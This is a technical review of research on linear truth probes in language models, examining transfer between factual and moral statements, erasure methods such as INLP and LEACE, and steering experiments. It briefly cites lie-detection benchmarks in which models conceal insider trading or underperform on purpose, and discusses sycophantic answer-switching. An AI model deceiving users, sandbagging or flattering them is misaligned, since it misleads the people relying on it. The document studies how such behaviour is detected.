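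The probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on these answers. Changing the social situation hurt their performance much more than changing the subject from chromosomes to right and wrong. In both the sycophancy and moral test sets, the reply means little by itself, which might have made both difficult. "The best answer is (D)" depends on the question, just as "This is wrong." depends on the act. But the probes still transferred to the moral verdicts, so this dependence cannot by itself explain the failure on sycophancy.

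The failure on sycophancy may have a simpler explanation. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that switches to the expert's answer may have come to rate that answer as more likely to be right. The switches were most common where the model had been least confident, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, a truth probe that scored the new answer highly would be working properly, and the answer would be wrongly labelled a lie. A probe trained on the sycophancy data did separate the two cases, but it could have done so by detecting whether the user's answer matched the one the model favoured at first.

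In the expectation-inverted set, the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement is labeled as a lie. A probe that detects literal truth should have an AUROC near 0 on this set, and a probe that detects whether the reply is what the user expects should have one near 1. The observed AUROC is about 0.55, so the probes probably respond partly to literal truth and partly to what the user expects.

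The factual training data cannot separate truth from being the expected reply, because a user who says "Please tell me a fact." expects a true claim. Some of the transfer to moral verdicts may therefore come from a direction that represents whether a reply is expected. This confound is much like compliance, and the test proposed for compliance would show how much of the transfer it explains.

### What did "true" mean for the moral items?

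In their main text, Ying and colleagues define ethical truth as behaviour that people generally recognise as ethical, with the example "I told the jury the correct information". Taken literally, this makes an item true when it describes a good act. But in the chat format shown in their appendix, a verdict follows each act, which suggests that an item is true when its verdict is correct. They do not state which rule they used for labelling, or whether each act appeared with both verdicts. They have published the code for all their experiments, and its labelling step would settle the question.

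The choice changes what successful transfer would mean. The table gives the AUROC that three idealised fact-trained probes would have under three possible designs, assuming equal numbers of good and bad acts. The last column is there because Gemini made many of the false facts by adding "not", so a probe could have learned to associate that word with falsehood.

| What makes an item "true" | Probe detects only correct verdicts | Probe detects only good acts | Probe treats "not" as false |
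|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict is correct, and each act appears with both verdicts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The act is good, and each act appears with both verdicts | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The act is good, and each act appears only with its correct verdict | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The design in the top row fits the rest of the study best, because in the other four kinds of truth the label applies to the assistant's reply. Writing two different verdicts would also serve little purpose if the label depended on the act alone. If the study used this design, effective transfer means the probes detected something about the match between act and verdict, since detecting only good acts or only the word "not" could not raise the score above chance.

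The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the results. Every good act would be paired with "This is not wrong." and every bad one with "This is wrong.", so a probe trained on the moral items could succeed just by classifying statements with "not" as true. That probe should do worse than chance on the factual statements, where "not" more often marks a falsehood. But Ying and colleagues report that the moral probe transferred well to facts.

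The middle row remains possible, and it would make the result stranger because a probe trained on the moral items would learn to detect good acts. Having 23 pairs of chromosomes is not morally good, so this probe should score close to chance on empirical facts unless the model represents goodness and truth along a common direction. Lu, Song and Wang propose that models do something like this. Under this design, the experiment would support their proposal but would not show whether the model distinguishes correct moral verdicts from incorrect ones.

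The labelling rule matters more when activations are averaged over the reply. In "This is wrong.", the words "This" and "is" probably make up half of the tokens in the average. Their activations cannot contain the verdict because it comes later, but they can contain information about the act, and the model may already be predicting a verdict. If the labels depend on the verdict and each act appears with both verdicts, information about the act is the same for correct and incorrect items and only adds noise, but if the labels depend on the act, the probe can use that information to predict them.

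### Could wording or format explain the transfer?

Ying and colleagues do not report a baseline for how much transfer wording alone would produce. They did plot activations along the directions of greatest variance, and found true and false statements mixed together. This is evidence against a large difference in style between true and false statements, but the plot covers only the four non-moral kinds of truth.

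If each act appears with both verdicts and the labels follow the verdict, the floor should be close to 0.5, because wording cues give no advantage. Transfer from morals to facts is even harder to attribute to wording. The moral probe sorted statements about chemistry and *Peter Pan*, although it was trained on two fixed replies and the tokens it read contained no vocabulary from either subject.

Wording could explain more of the transfer if the labels follow the act, because some words occur mostly in descriptions of bad behaviour. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* tested a classifier that only averaged the vectors of the words in a scenario. After training on ETHICS itself, it was right on 62.9% of commonsense test items, where guessing gives 50%, and on 44.0% of a harder test set that excluded items small models found easy. These figures cover both long and short scenarios. A classifier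 trained only on facts would probably do worse, since it would have had far less chance to learn which words go with bad acts. Wording is therefore a poor explanation for strong transfer under either labelling rule.

The word "wrong" poses a subtler problem because it can mean "immoral" or "incorrect". Suppose the user writes "I painted the room red with Alex's blood" and the assistant replies "This is wrong." The model might process the reply partly as a denial that this happened. Shocking acts are often less believable than ordinary ones, so on that reading the reply would tend to seem true after a shocking act and false after an ordinary one, which matches the moral labels. A probe could then appear to transfer to moral verdicts while still detecting whether a factual claim is plausible.

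Pairing each act with both verdicts does not remove this confound. If "wrong" is read as "false", "This is not wrong." means "this is true" and is correct after believable acts. Replacing "wrong" with "immoral" would remove the confound. The ambiguity is probably smaller in the original ETHICS experiments, where GPT-3's prompt included 32 solved examples before the short scenario to be judged. These examples showed that "wrong" was a moral label. The format that Ying and colleagues print contains only the act and the verdict.

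The format could also have made transfer harder. A factual claim in FLEED is a complete sentence whose truth does not depend on the user's request, while the correctness of a moral verdict depends on what "this" refers to. A probe can classify such a verdict only if the model's representation of the reply includes information about the act. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) examined whether probe scores behave like the conditional probability of a statement given the preceding text, and concluded that truth directions are sensitive to context. Probes need this sensitivity to score moral verdicts of this form, although it is a drawback when they score isolated facts.

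The items in FLEED are also all very short. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations that end in a lie, but poorly to longer ones. A moral scenario of under 100 characters followed by a reply of three or four words is the easier case. We therefore can't infer from the good transfer that Ying and colleagues report how a fact-trained probe would perform at the end of a long discussion of a moral problem.

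### How narrow are the moral cases?

The ETHICS researchers tried to avoid difficult cases by telling workers to stay away from divisive topics, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and by assuming ordinary circumstances throughout. For example, "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. The result therefore covers only verdicts that almost nobody would dispute.

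A model may need little specifically moral knowledge to reach many of these verdicts. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* describes the commonsense task as a difficult variation of sentiment prediction, where a model must work out whether people would react positively or negatively to an event. It also stresses the distinction between knowing what is the case and knowing what ought to be. A model could recognise that the blood in Alex's case implies an injury, predict that readers would be horrified, and conclude that "This is wrong." is the accepted reply. A truth probe might then transfer because the model treats the verdict as a fact about how people react. On items with such wide agreement, this fact and the moral claim always receive the same label.

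The verdicts also don't match the original labels exactly. Workers wrote the harmless scenarios to be "not clearly wrong", which is weaker than "not wrong". If the narrator does something slightly selfish, most annotators might agree that it isn't clearly wrong, while the model treats "This is not wrong." as doubtful. Such items would lower the transfer score even if the model represented factual and moral correctness in the same way.

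Problems in other parts of ETHICS are a further reason for caution. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), who both have academic training in philosophy, relabelled 100 random items from each of the parts on utilitarianism, duties and virtues. They disagreed with the crowd workers on 19% of the utilitarian items, where the task was to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios. They found that a reader could answer 18% of the items about duties just by knowing what is physically impossible.

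Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin did not relabel the commonsense part, so their error rates may not apply to the scenarios in FLEED. But items that require only factual knowledge are a particular problem for a test of transfer from facts to morals, because a fact-trained probe could score well on them without detecting moral correctness. Counting such items among the 4,000 in FLEED and recalculating the score without them would show whether they affect the result.

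ETHICS also allows a harder test. It includes about 1,000 long scenarios from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, chosen because voters were almost evenly split. Other long scenarios come from the same forum, but at least 95% of the votes on each agree. Comparing a fact-trained probe's scores on the two groups would hold length and style roughly constant while varying the level of agreement. If the probe separated the two verdicts only where people agree, it might be detecting accepted opinion. If it also separated them clearly on the disputed scenarios, the model would appear to encode a verdict of its own, although there would be no agreed label to check that verdict against.

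## Is there one shared direction or several overlapping ones?

If a probe trained on factual statements also ranks moral verdicts correctly, it must rely on something that factual and moral statements share. This doesn't show that the model has a single truth direction, because logistic regression gives weight to anything that separates its training examples. One probe can therefore mix a direction that works for every kind of statement with others that work for only one kind.

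Suppose a model represents the correctness of factual statements on coordinates 1 and 2, and the correctness of moral verdicts on coordinates 1 and 3, with +1 for correct and −1 for incorrect. A probe trained on factual statements weights the first two coordinates equally. On moral verdicts, coordinate 2 varies at random, regardless of correctness. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the probe's AUROC is above 0.99, and a researcher might conclude that facts and moral verdicts share a single direction, missing coordinate 3. If its standard deviation is 10, the AUROC is 0.56, and the researcher might conclude that facts and moral verdicts have nothing in common, missing coordinate 1.

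Ying and colleagues argue that earlier work made mistakes of this sort. They instead propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which is that a model has truth directions at many levels of generality, with some working for every kind of statement, some for several kinds, and some for only one.

Part of their evidence for fully general directions comes from a probe they trained on ten datasets together: the five kinds of truth, the two sets of lies described earlier, and three benchmarks in which a model lies while playing a role, conceals insider trading or underperforms on purpose. On each dataset, the joint probe did about as well as the best probe trained on a single dataset.

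If a probe trained on both factual and moral statements classifies both well, that is weak evidence of a common representation. A model could keep factual correctness on one coordinate and moral correctness on another, with no overlap, and a probe with weights (1, 1) would still classify both. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility when they suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones. Better evidence would be a probe trained only on factual statements that also works on moral ones, because it had no moral examples from which to learn a second coordinate.

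### Comparing the directions themselves

Comparing the probes' weights may not resolve ambiguous transfer scores, because the ordinary cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine defined earlier, cos_Σ, can have opposite signs.

Suppose two probes are w_A = (1, 5) and w_B = (1, −5), and the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.0001 along the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. Weighting by the activation variances gives (1 − 0.0025)/(1 + 0.0025), or about 0.995. The second coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it barely changes either score even when multiplied by 5 or −5.

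Real activations are similarly uneven. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Across their pairs of datasets, a linear fit using the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Such a close fit called for an explanation, which Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, supplied. Let s be a probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the test data: the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the spread of scores within each group. With equal numbers of true and false statements and normally distributed scores,

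AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula compares the probe with the best possible probe for the test data, and holds when that best probe separates the classes very well. At s = 1 the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine 0.45. At s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

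Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found an R² of at least 0.93 in all eight comparisons, which covered three models, several layers, and tasks as unrelated to truth as classifying gender. The ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06.

The derivation also shows that a weighted cosine is close to the transfer score on another scale, and calculating it requires labelled examples of the target kind. We can therefore infer little from a high value between a fact probe and a moral probe except that the fact probe transfers to moral statements. We can't infer whether the moral probe could have used other directions.

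It is mainly useful for avoiding an unsupported inference from low ordinary cosines. *Correctness Is a Direction (2026)* found cosines below 0.16 in absolute value between the correctness directions for three question benchmarks in Qwen and Llama models, and inferred that the models represent separate notions of correctness along separate dimensions. Low cosines alone cannot support that inference, or the similar one Azizian and colleagues drew about factual tasks.

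*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway (2026)*, which studies sycophancy and lying, proposes a different remedy, using a difference of means. It attributes the low cosines between trained probes to overfitting on task-specific variation, and argues that a difference of means captures only the shared part. But a difference of means can also include parts that aren't shared. In the three-coordinate example above, the difference of means for facts is (2, 2, 0), which includes the coordinate that moral verdicts don't use. The Mahalanobis cosine is also less reliable for such directions. Its R² fell to 0.79 when Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used a difference of means as the reference.

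### Removing directions in stages

To look for directions that ordinary probes would not isolate, Ying and colleagues adapted a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It starts by training a probe w and then removes its direction from every activation:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

Training a second probe on what remains after removing the first direction gives a second direction at right angles to it. Repeating the process gives a third, and so on. Stratified INLP, a version of this method, starts with all the datasets and then moves to smaller groups, removing the directions found at each stage before starting the next.

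| Stage | Training data | Directions extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All domains together | 5 |
| 2 | Definitional, empirical, logical and fictional | 3 |
| 3 | Definitional, empirical and fictional | 6 |
| 4 | Each domain alone | 4 per domain |

The first direction from stage 1 classified every domain well, with accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, so its accuracy on moral verdicts must have been at least 0.85. By contrast, most of the directions from stage 4 classified new examples from their own domain accurately but were close to chance on the other domains.

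Moral statements are not included after stage 1. Read literally, the grouping suggests that moral correctness shares five directions with everything else, including sycophancy, and that the four non-moral kinds share further directions that moral correctness does not.

But a researcher, rather than the procedure, determines the groups by deciding which datasets to train on at each stage. Ying and colleagues give no rule for that decision and report no run in which moral statements joined the second or third group. They probably looked at which kinds of statement still transferred to one another, but another possible reason for setting the moral data aside is that it came from a different source from the other four kinds, used a different chat format and was more than three times as large.

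The numbers are also uncertain because an appendix describes a different sequence: five directions for all domains, three for the honesty benchmarks, four for the non-moral kinds, and ten for the definitional, empirical and fictional group. In both versions, only the first group includes moral statements.

The number of directions also doesn't show how many separate notions of truth a model has. In the earlier example, a true statement adds (1, 0) to an activation, a false one subtracts it, and sentence length adds a varying multiple of (1, 1). Logistic regression finds roughly (1, −1), which cancels length. INLP removes that direction and leaves (1, 1), along which true statements still tend to score higher. If the multiple has a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC along (1, 1) is 0.92. INLP would then find two truth directions at right angles, even though truth changes the activation along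 only one.

Ying and colleagues say they chose INLP because it yields several accurate directions, though they acknowledge that it is not ideal for erasing a concept. The figures 5, 3, 6 and 4 are best read as counts of usable probes.

### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

LEACE, the method of Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, does not leave this residue. For a label with two values, the general formula in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reduces to

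x′ = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference between the average true and average false activation, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The fraction measures how true the statement looks, using the direction that reads truth best. LEACE then subtracts that amount along δ, the direction in which true and false statements actually differ.

In the sentence-length example, the best direction for reading the label is (1, −1), which gives +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, whatever the length. LEACE multiplies (1, 0) by this value and subtracts the result. This leaves only the multiple of (1, 1) due to length, from which no linear probe can recover the label. LEACE therefore removes all the linear information about the label in one step, whereas INLP removed only part of it.

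Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one of the five kinds of truth at a time from the activations. After each erasure, they trained new probes on every dataset and tested them on all the others.

After one kind of truth was erased, new probes for that kind fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, while new probes for the other kinds did essentially as well as before on their own data. So a new moral probe could still classify moral verdicts after definitional, empirical, logical or fictional truth was erased, and new factual probes could still classify facts after moral truth was erased.

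This result rules out the strictest single-direction account, in which factual and moral statements have the same δ. Substituting that δ for x − μ in the formula gives δ − δ = 0, so erasing factual truth would remove the whole difference between correct and incorrect moral verdicts, and no new linear probe could find it. The moral probes still found it, so the moral difference must include something that the factual one lacks.

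Transfer between the new probes gives more detailed information. The table shows what three accounts predict for a moral probe trained after definitional truth is erased.

| Account | Tested on moral verdicts | Tested on logical statements |
|---|---|---|
| One direction serves every kind | chance | chance |
| One general direction, plus a private one for each kind | good | chance |
| Some directions serve several kinds but not all | good | good if moral and logical truth share a direction that definitional truth lacks |

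Under the second account, any erasure should destroy all transfer between kinds, because it removes the only direction they have in common. Ying and colleagues found instead that the new probes transferred well to some kinds and failed completely on others, depending on which kind they had erased and which they had trained on. That pattern favours the third account. They plot the individual scores but describe the pattern only in general terms, without stating which factual kinds the moral probes could still classify.

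Neither result shows how large the separate parts are. Suppose a true fact adds (1, 0) to an activation and a correct moral verdict adds (1, 0.1), with false and incorrect statements subtracting the same amounts. The factual and moral directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.995, and the second coordinate accounts for about 1% of the moral direction's squared length. If the coordinates vary independently among the facts, erasing factual truth removes the first coordinate and leaves the second. If random variation in the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.02, a new moral probe trained after the erasure is still almost perfect, because it can give that small signal a large weight.

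AUROC can therefore stay near 1 even when most of the signal is lost. The same caution applies to directions shared by a few kinds of statement. A slight tilt common to moral and logical statements would be enough for a new probe to transfer between them, even if one general direction accounted for nearly all of the signal before the erasure.

### How much capacity do the kinds share?

Ying and colleagues tried to measure the overlap by fitting a model to their transfer and erasure scores. The model allows a separate subspace for every possible group of domains, so ten domains would allow 1,023 subspaces. Each probe relies on each subspace to some degree, up to that subspace's capacity. The model treats the amount by which a probe's AUROC on another domain exceeds 0.5 as the sum of the probe's reliance on all the subspaces that contain both domains. Erasing a domain sets every subspace that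 contains it to zero.

For example, suppose a moral probe relies to degree 0.2 on a subspace shared by all domains and to degree 0.3 on a subspace shared only by moral, definitional and logical statements. Its predicted AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0 on logical statements and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 on fictional ones. Erasing fictional truth removes the first subspace and lowers the score on logical statements to 0.8. Erasing definitional truth removes both subspaces and lowers that score to 0.5.

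A solver then searched for capacities that reproduced the observed scores, with a penalty on total capacity to keep the solution simple. It assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains, rather than to a single subspace shared by all domains or to subspaces specific to one domain.

Ying and colleagues mention ethical, definitional and logical truth as one of the shared groups. This is hard to reconcile with the stages of Stratified INLP, where moral statements share with logical and definitional ones only what every domain shares. It is another reason to treat those stages as a choice made for the analysis.

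Ying and colleagues regard the capacity result as mathematical validation of their hypothesis, but the model cannot reproduce their own main findings. The subspaces available to a probe for domain A either include a second domain E or do not. Adding the two groups together gives an identity:

A's score on A = A's score on E + A's score on A after erasing E

Each of the three quantities is the amount by which an AUROC exceeds 0.5, so none can be larger than 0.5. Let A be definitional truth and E empirical truth. The definitional probe transferred to empirical facts with an AUROC of 0.99, which contributes 0.49. After empirical truth was erased, a new definitional probe classified definitional statements about as well as before, which contributes at least another 0.45 or so. Under the model, the left side would have to be about 0.94, but its maximum is 0.5.

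The conflict arises because the model adds contributions without a ceiling and keeps each probe's reliance fixed, although the researchers retrained the probes after each erasure. A real probe can use either of two good directions and gain almost nothing from the second while the first is still there. Because the equations cannot all hold, the solver can only fit them approximately, which may partly explain why its solutions tend toward groups of three to six. The uneven transfer after erasure is better evidence of partial overlap than the fitted capacities are.

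### Weighing the two readings

The erasure results contradict the claim that facts and morals share strictly one direction, but a looser version remains plausible. A model could have one dominant direction for correctness, which would explain the transfer from facts to moral verdicts, and many weaker ones that matter mainly once the dominant one is removed. The spectrum hypothesis allows for this, but it equally allows for factual and moral statements to share only a small part of their directions. Both arrangements are compatible with near-perfect scores.

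This flexibility is a weakness as well as a strength, because the hypothesis fits both good and poor transfer and does not predict how well probes should transfer to moral statements. It does rule out the extremes. A single direction would have been the better explanation if erasing one kind of truth had destroyed all the others, and separate directions would have been better if no probe had ever transferred.

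*The Confidence Manifold (2026)* also suggests that correctness occupies several dimensions, though not a large number. It restricted probes to subspaces of increasing size in 11 models and found that they performed best with two to eight dimensions and worse with more. In GPT-2, a small early model, the score fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. The study does not establish what each dimension encodes. The dimensions need not correspond to subject areas, since affirmative and negated sentences alone can require two.

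For moral statements, the answer depends largely on how Ying and colleagues labelled their items, which remains unclear. If they labelled each item by whether its verdict was correct, and paired each act with both verdicts, then their moral probe, which still worked after factual truth was erased, was reading moral correctness from something outside the erased direction. If they labelled items by whether the act was good, the probe may only have detected harmful acts. A model with exactly one truth direction could produce the same result, since it would still need to represent harm.

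## Does steering along one direction shift the other kind of judgment?

If factual and moral judgments depend on a common direction, steering a model along a direction found in one kind of judgment should change its answers on the other. The best evidence for this is from steering that goes from values to facts. Lu, Song and Wang found a direction in a model's opinions on social and political questions, then used it to change the model's answers about passports and alphabetical order. The evidence that steering along a factual direction changes moral verdicts is much weaker.

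### An axis built from political opinions

Lu, Song and Wang worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model. They collected 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and told the model to answer A to support a statement or B to oppose it. In a second version, the model rated each statement from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support).

To build the axis, they took 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answers, and computed the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. For activations x₁ to xₙ with average μ, this is the vector V of length 1 that maximises

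Σᵢ (V · (xᵢ − μ))²

The formula uses no labels. Lu, Song and Wang used the model's answers only to decide which end of the axis to call "support". They named it the Valence-Assent Axis.

Unlike a moral truth probe, the axis separates statements the model supports from statements it opposes, whether or not the model is right, because a statement about abortion law has no agreed correct answer. None of the statements resembles the uncontroversial verdicts in the ETHICS dataset.

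Steering adds aV to the activations of every token at one middle layer. Lu, Song and Wang found the widest range of a in which the model's average support for the value statements rose steadily in both the A/B and the rating format. They then rescaled that range to run from −1 to 1 and tested 11 strengths within it. Choosing the range this way guarantees that steering shifts the value judgments, so the informative results are those on other tasks.

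### How closely does the value axis match an axis for truth?

Lu, Song and Wang built two more axes in the same way. For valence, the model classified 80 words as positive or negative. For truth, it judged 100 statements about the order of two letters in the alphabet as "right" or "wrong". They compared each new axis with the value axis in two ways. First, they projected the same activations onto both axes and correlated the scores. Second, they correlated the weights of the two vectors directly, which is close to taking their cosine.

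| Axis compared with the value axis | Correlation of scores | Correlation of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Valence of words | 0.964 | 0.556 |
| Truth of letter-order statements | 0.995 | 0.640 |

A third axis, from 1,000 sums of which half were false, correlated with the value axis at 0.988.

The correlation of scores equals the Mahalanobis cosine between the vectors, so it can be close to 1 even when the vectors differ considerably. For example, the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) have an ordinary cosine of 0.64. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along each of the others, the scores correlate at 0.994.

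Such a difference hardly matters for reading activations, but it can matter for steering. Adding a vector moves the activation along every coordinate where the vector is nonzero, including coordinates that normally barely vary. In the example, one unit of steering along the first axis moves the second coordinate by 0.6, or six times its usual standard deviation, while steering along the second axis doesn't change it. So the value axis and the letter-order axis could steer the model differently despite their correlation of 0.995.

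The valence axis is also not fully independent of truth, because its positive words include "true", "correct" and "logical" along with "moral", "kind" and "happy".

### What steering did to factual answers

Lu, Song and Wang first tested the value axis on 175 news headlines. Steering toward "support" made the model judge headlines more positively, with regression coefficients of 0.73 when it answered with letters and 0.84 when it gave ratings. A response between 0 and 1 cannot have a slope above about 0.68 across the 11 steering strengths, so these coefficients must be standardised. They show that the answers changed consistently with steering strength, but not by how much.

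The test of factual knowledge used 30 yes/no questions from TruthfulQA, and the model was asked to write out its reasoning before answering. Without steering, it answered 25 of the 30 correctly. One question was whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. Unsteered, the model put the figure at about 43% and answered yes. At a steering strength of −0.2, it gave the same figure and wrote that more than 20% have passports, but answered no. At −1, it answered no again, but its stated facts also changed, and it wrote that fewer than 20% have valid passports.

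Another language model, DeepSeek R1, graded the reasoning for factual accuracy and for consistency with the answer. Its grades agreed closely with those of two human experts on 120 examples. Lu, Song and Wang then measured how the quality of the reasoning changed as they steered the model toward or away from the correct answer. They call false reasoning that supports the given answer a "coherent hallucination". One unit of steering away from the correct answer multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 19 (95% credible interval roughly 10 to 43). On 30 pairs of words to alphabetize, the factor was about 11 when the model reasoned first and 14 when it answered first.

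From these results, they conclude that the axis makes the model build a justification for a verdict it is already inclined to give. But true reasoning followed by an answer that contradicts it, as in the passport example at −0.2, also became about 15 times as likely relative to sound reasoning, and the intervals for the two kinds of failure overlap heavily. Steering clearly changed the verdict, but these ratios don't show how often it also changed the reasons to match, because they compare each failure only with sound reasoning.

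A more open-ended task used 30 statements, including policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, and conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as "Aliens have visited Earth." The model had to evaluate each statement critically and give its conclusion in a sentence. Steering toward "support" moved its conclusions from opposition toward agreement, and its reasoning became less sound as its stance became more extreme. This is the most direct evidence that steering along a direction derived from opinions can shift judgments of value and fact together.

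### Agreement or truth?

An alternative explanation for the results is that the axis might encode a readiness to agree, which the model uses after it has assessed a claim, whatever the claim is about. Nearly every task asks the model for a verdict ("support", "right", "positive" or "yes"), and the activations that define the axes come from just before the model gives it. Those activations probably differ most according to which verdict is coming. If so, facts and values could still have quite separate representations up to that stage.

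Steering could make the model more willing to say yes, or it could make every claim look true to the model. Either effect would help on questions whose answer is yes and hurt on the rest, so measuring whether steering moves the model toward or away from the correct answer does not distinguish between them.

Cases in which the model answers wrongly are more useful, because only then does the model's agreement with a statement differ from the statement's truth. Qwen2.5-14B offers few such cases, since it got 92% of the letter-order statements right. In Gemma-2-9B, which got only 51% right, scores along the axis predicted the answer the model was about to give (AUROC 1.00) better than the correct answer (0.71). In the largest model tested, they predicted the correct answer better.

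Lu, Song and Wang accept much of this. They chose the word "assent" and describe the axis as a signal that determines whether the model endorses or rejects a proposition. They also predict that the axis will have little influence when the model doesn't need to take a stance, such as when it computes 3 + 8.

The controls are evidence against a simpler version of the objection, that steering only makes certain words or letters more likely. The answer that expressed support was "A" in the value task, the answer for a positive headline was "M", and both were high numbers in the rating formats. The favourable option came first when the model chose between letters and last when it used the rating scale, so a preference for the first option cannot explain both results. In the task with aliens and working weeks, the model wrote a full sentence rather than a letter or number.

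The model also chose between two words after a meaningless row of X's, which gave it no claim to accept or reject. Of the 100 pairs, 80 contrasted a favourable word with an unfavourable one, such as "fair" and "unfair", and 20 were neutral, such as "banana" and "apple". The neutral pairs check whether steering disturbs choices in general, and swapping the two words controls for position. Steering affected choices in this task too, which suggests the axis represents some valence as well as agreement. But the favourable words include "support", "correct" and "true", which are close to the verdicts in the other tasks.

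Other steering research has a standard check for a general "yes" bias, which is to ask the steered model unrelated questions that it would normally answer with "no". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which studies whether models notice concepts that researchers insert into their activations, asked two models 20 such questions while steering them. In one, a Qwen model, steering raised the rate of "yes" answers on only one question, about having a special interest in fruit. In both models, steering generally favoured "no".

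That check would be less decisive for the Valence-Assent Axis, since a direction that made false claims look true would also produce "yes" on questions whose answer is normally "no". A reversed question is better, such as "Is it false that 'ice' comes before 'house' in alphabetical order?" The answer should be "no" if steering makes the model treat the claim inside the question as true, and "yes" if steering makes it agree with whatever it is asked. Lu, Song and Wang asked whether statements were right or wrong, and whether the model supported or opposed them, but did not reverse the questions in this way.

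### Steering with directions trained on truth

Ying and colleagues steered with directions that came from labelled true and false statements. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions with checked answers. For each question q, they paired the correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and calculated

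diff(q) = log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q)

An increase in diff means the model favours the correct answer more strongly over the wrong one. They obtained the directions with Stratified INLP, which removes general directions before looking for specific ones. This gave one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones, drawn from the five kinds of truth, sycophantic answers and several factual datasets by other researchers. They multiplied each direction by −2 and added it to the output of the small neural network in layer 15.

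The domain-specific directions raised diff by an average of 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. If the correct answer was originally twice as likely as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 would make it 2.10 times as likely, and −0.07 would make it 1.86 times as likely. The effects grew to about +0.10 and −0.11 on the 10% of questions where the model was most confident of the correct answer. They were close to zero where it had given the wrong answer a higher probability, so steering changed the model's confidence without correcting its mistakes.

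Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which SimpleQA does not test. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which fits this explanation. They also suggest that general directions may be only combinations of specific ones, useful for detecting whether a statement is true but not part of how the model produces answers.

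The effective domain-specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely and left the correct answer's probability unchanged. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. Another possible explanation is that steering along the general direction simply flattened the model's predictions, moving probability from the most likely continuations to unlikely ones.

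Steering along random directions would help rule out such a disturbance, but Ying and colleagues don't describe trying this or steering with the opposite sign. In *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), steering a Qwen model along a direction for one form of moral judgment changed the gap between the scores of two answers by 1.72 on average, but two random directions also changed it, by 0.78 and 0.64. Effects as small as 0.05 and 0.07 need the same comparison before we can attribute them to truth.

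The experiment didn't measure moral answers, so it can't show whether steering along a factual direction changes moral verdicts. It may include a test of the reverse. Moral verdicts were among the five kinds of truth, so one of the 14 specific directions should have come from them, and its effect on SimpleQA would show whether steering along a moral direction changes factual answers. Ying and colleagues discuss the average of the 14 and don't single out that direction. It would also be an unusual choice for this test, because the procedure had already removed the directions that moral verdicts share with facts.

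### Why the two results can differ

Lu, Song and Wang report strong steering along a shared axis, whereas steering along the general direction in the other experiment did slight harm. These findings are compatible, mainly because one experiment measured how readily the model accepts a claim and the other measured how well it tells a correct answer from a wrong one.

Suppose a model accepts true statements with a probability of 0.8 and false ones with a probability of 0.2, and steering adds 1 to the log-odds of accepting any statement. The two probabilities rise to 0.92 and 0.40. On a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, the model now accepts 66% instead of 50%, but its accuracy drops from 80% to 76%. Steering by the same amount in the other direction also lowers accuracy to 76%. Steering can therefore strongly change what the model accepts while making it slightly less accurate.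 The general direction may have worked this way, since it made both correct and wrong answers more likely.

The tasks also differ in that SimpleQA questions ask for a name or a date, not for agreement with a claim. If, as Lu, Song and Wang propose, their axis acts when the model takes a stance, even an exact copy of it should have little effect on SimpleQA answers.

The directions probably differ too. The Valence-Assent Axis is, by construction, the direction of greatest variation just before the model answers. Ying and colleagues found that the directions of greatest variation in their data did not separate true statements from false ones, so their truth directions must be different from these. They also took their steering vectors from classifiers, which can steer much less well than a difference of means. They used one fixed strength, while Lu, Song and Wang used the full range of strengths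 at which steering worked on their value statements. Testing both directions in the same model, on the same yes/no claims and open questions, could separate these causes.

### Do factual directions change moral verdicts?

No published experiment appears to derive a direction from plain true and false statements, steer a model along it, and measure whether the model's moral judgments shift as predicted. Several come close, but each differs from this design in a way that affects what it can show.

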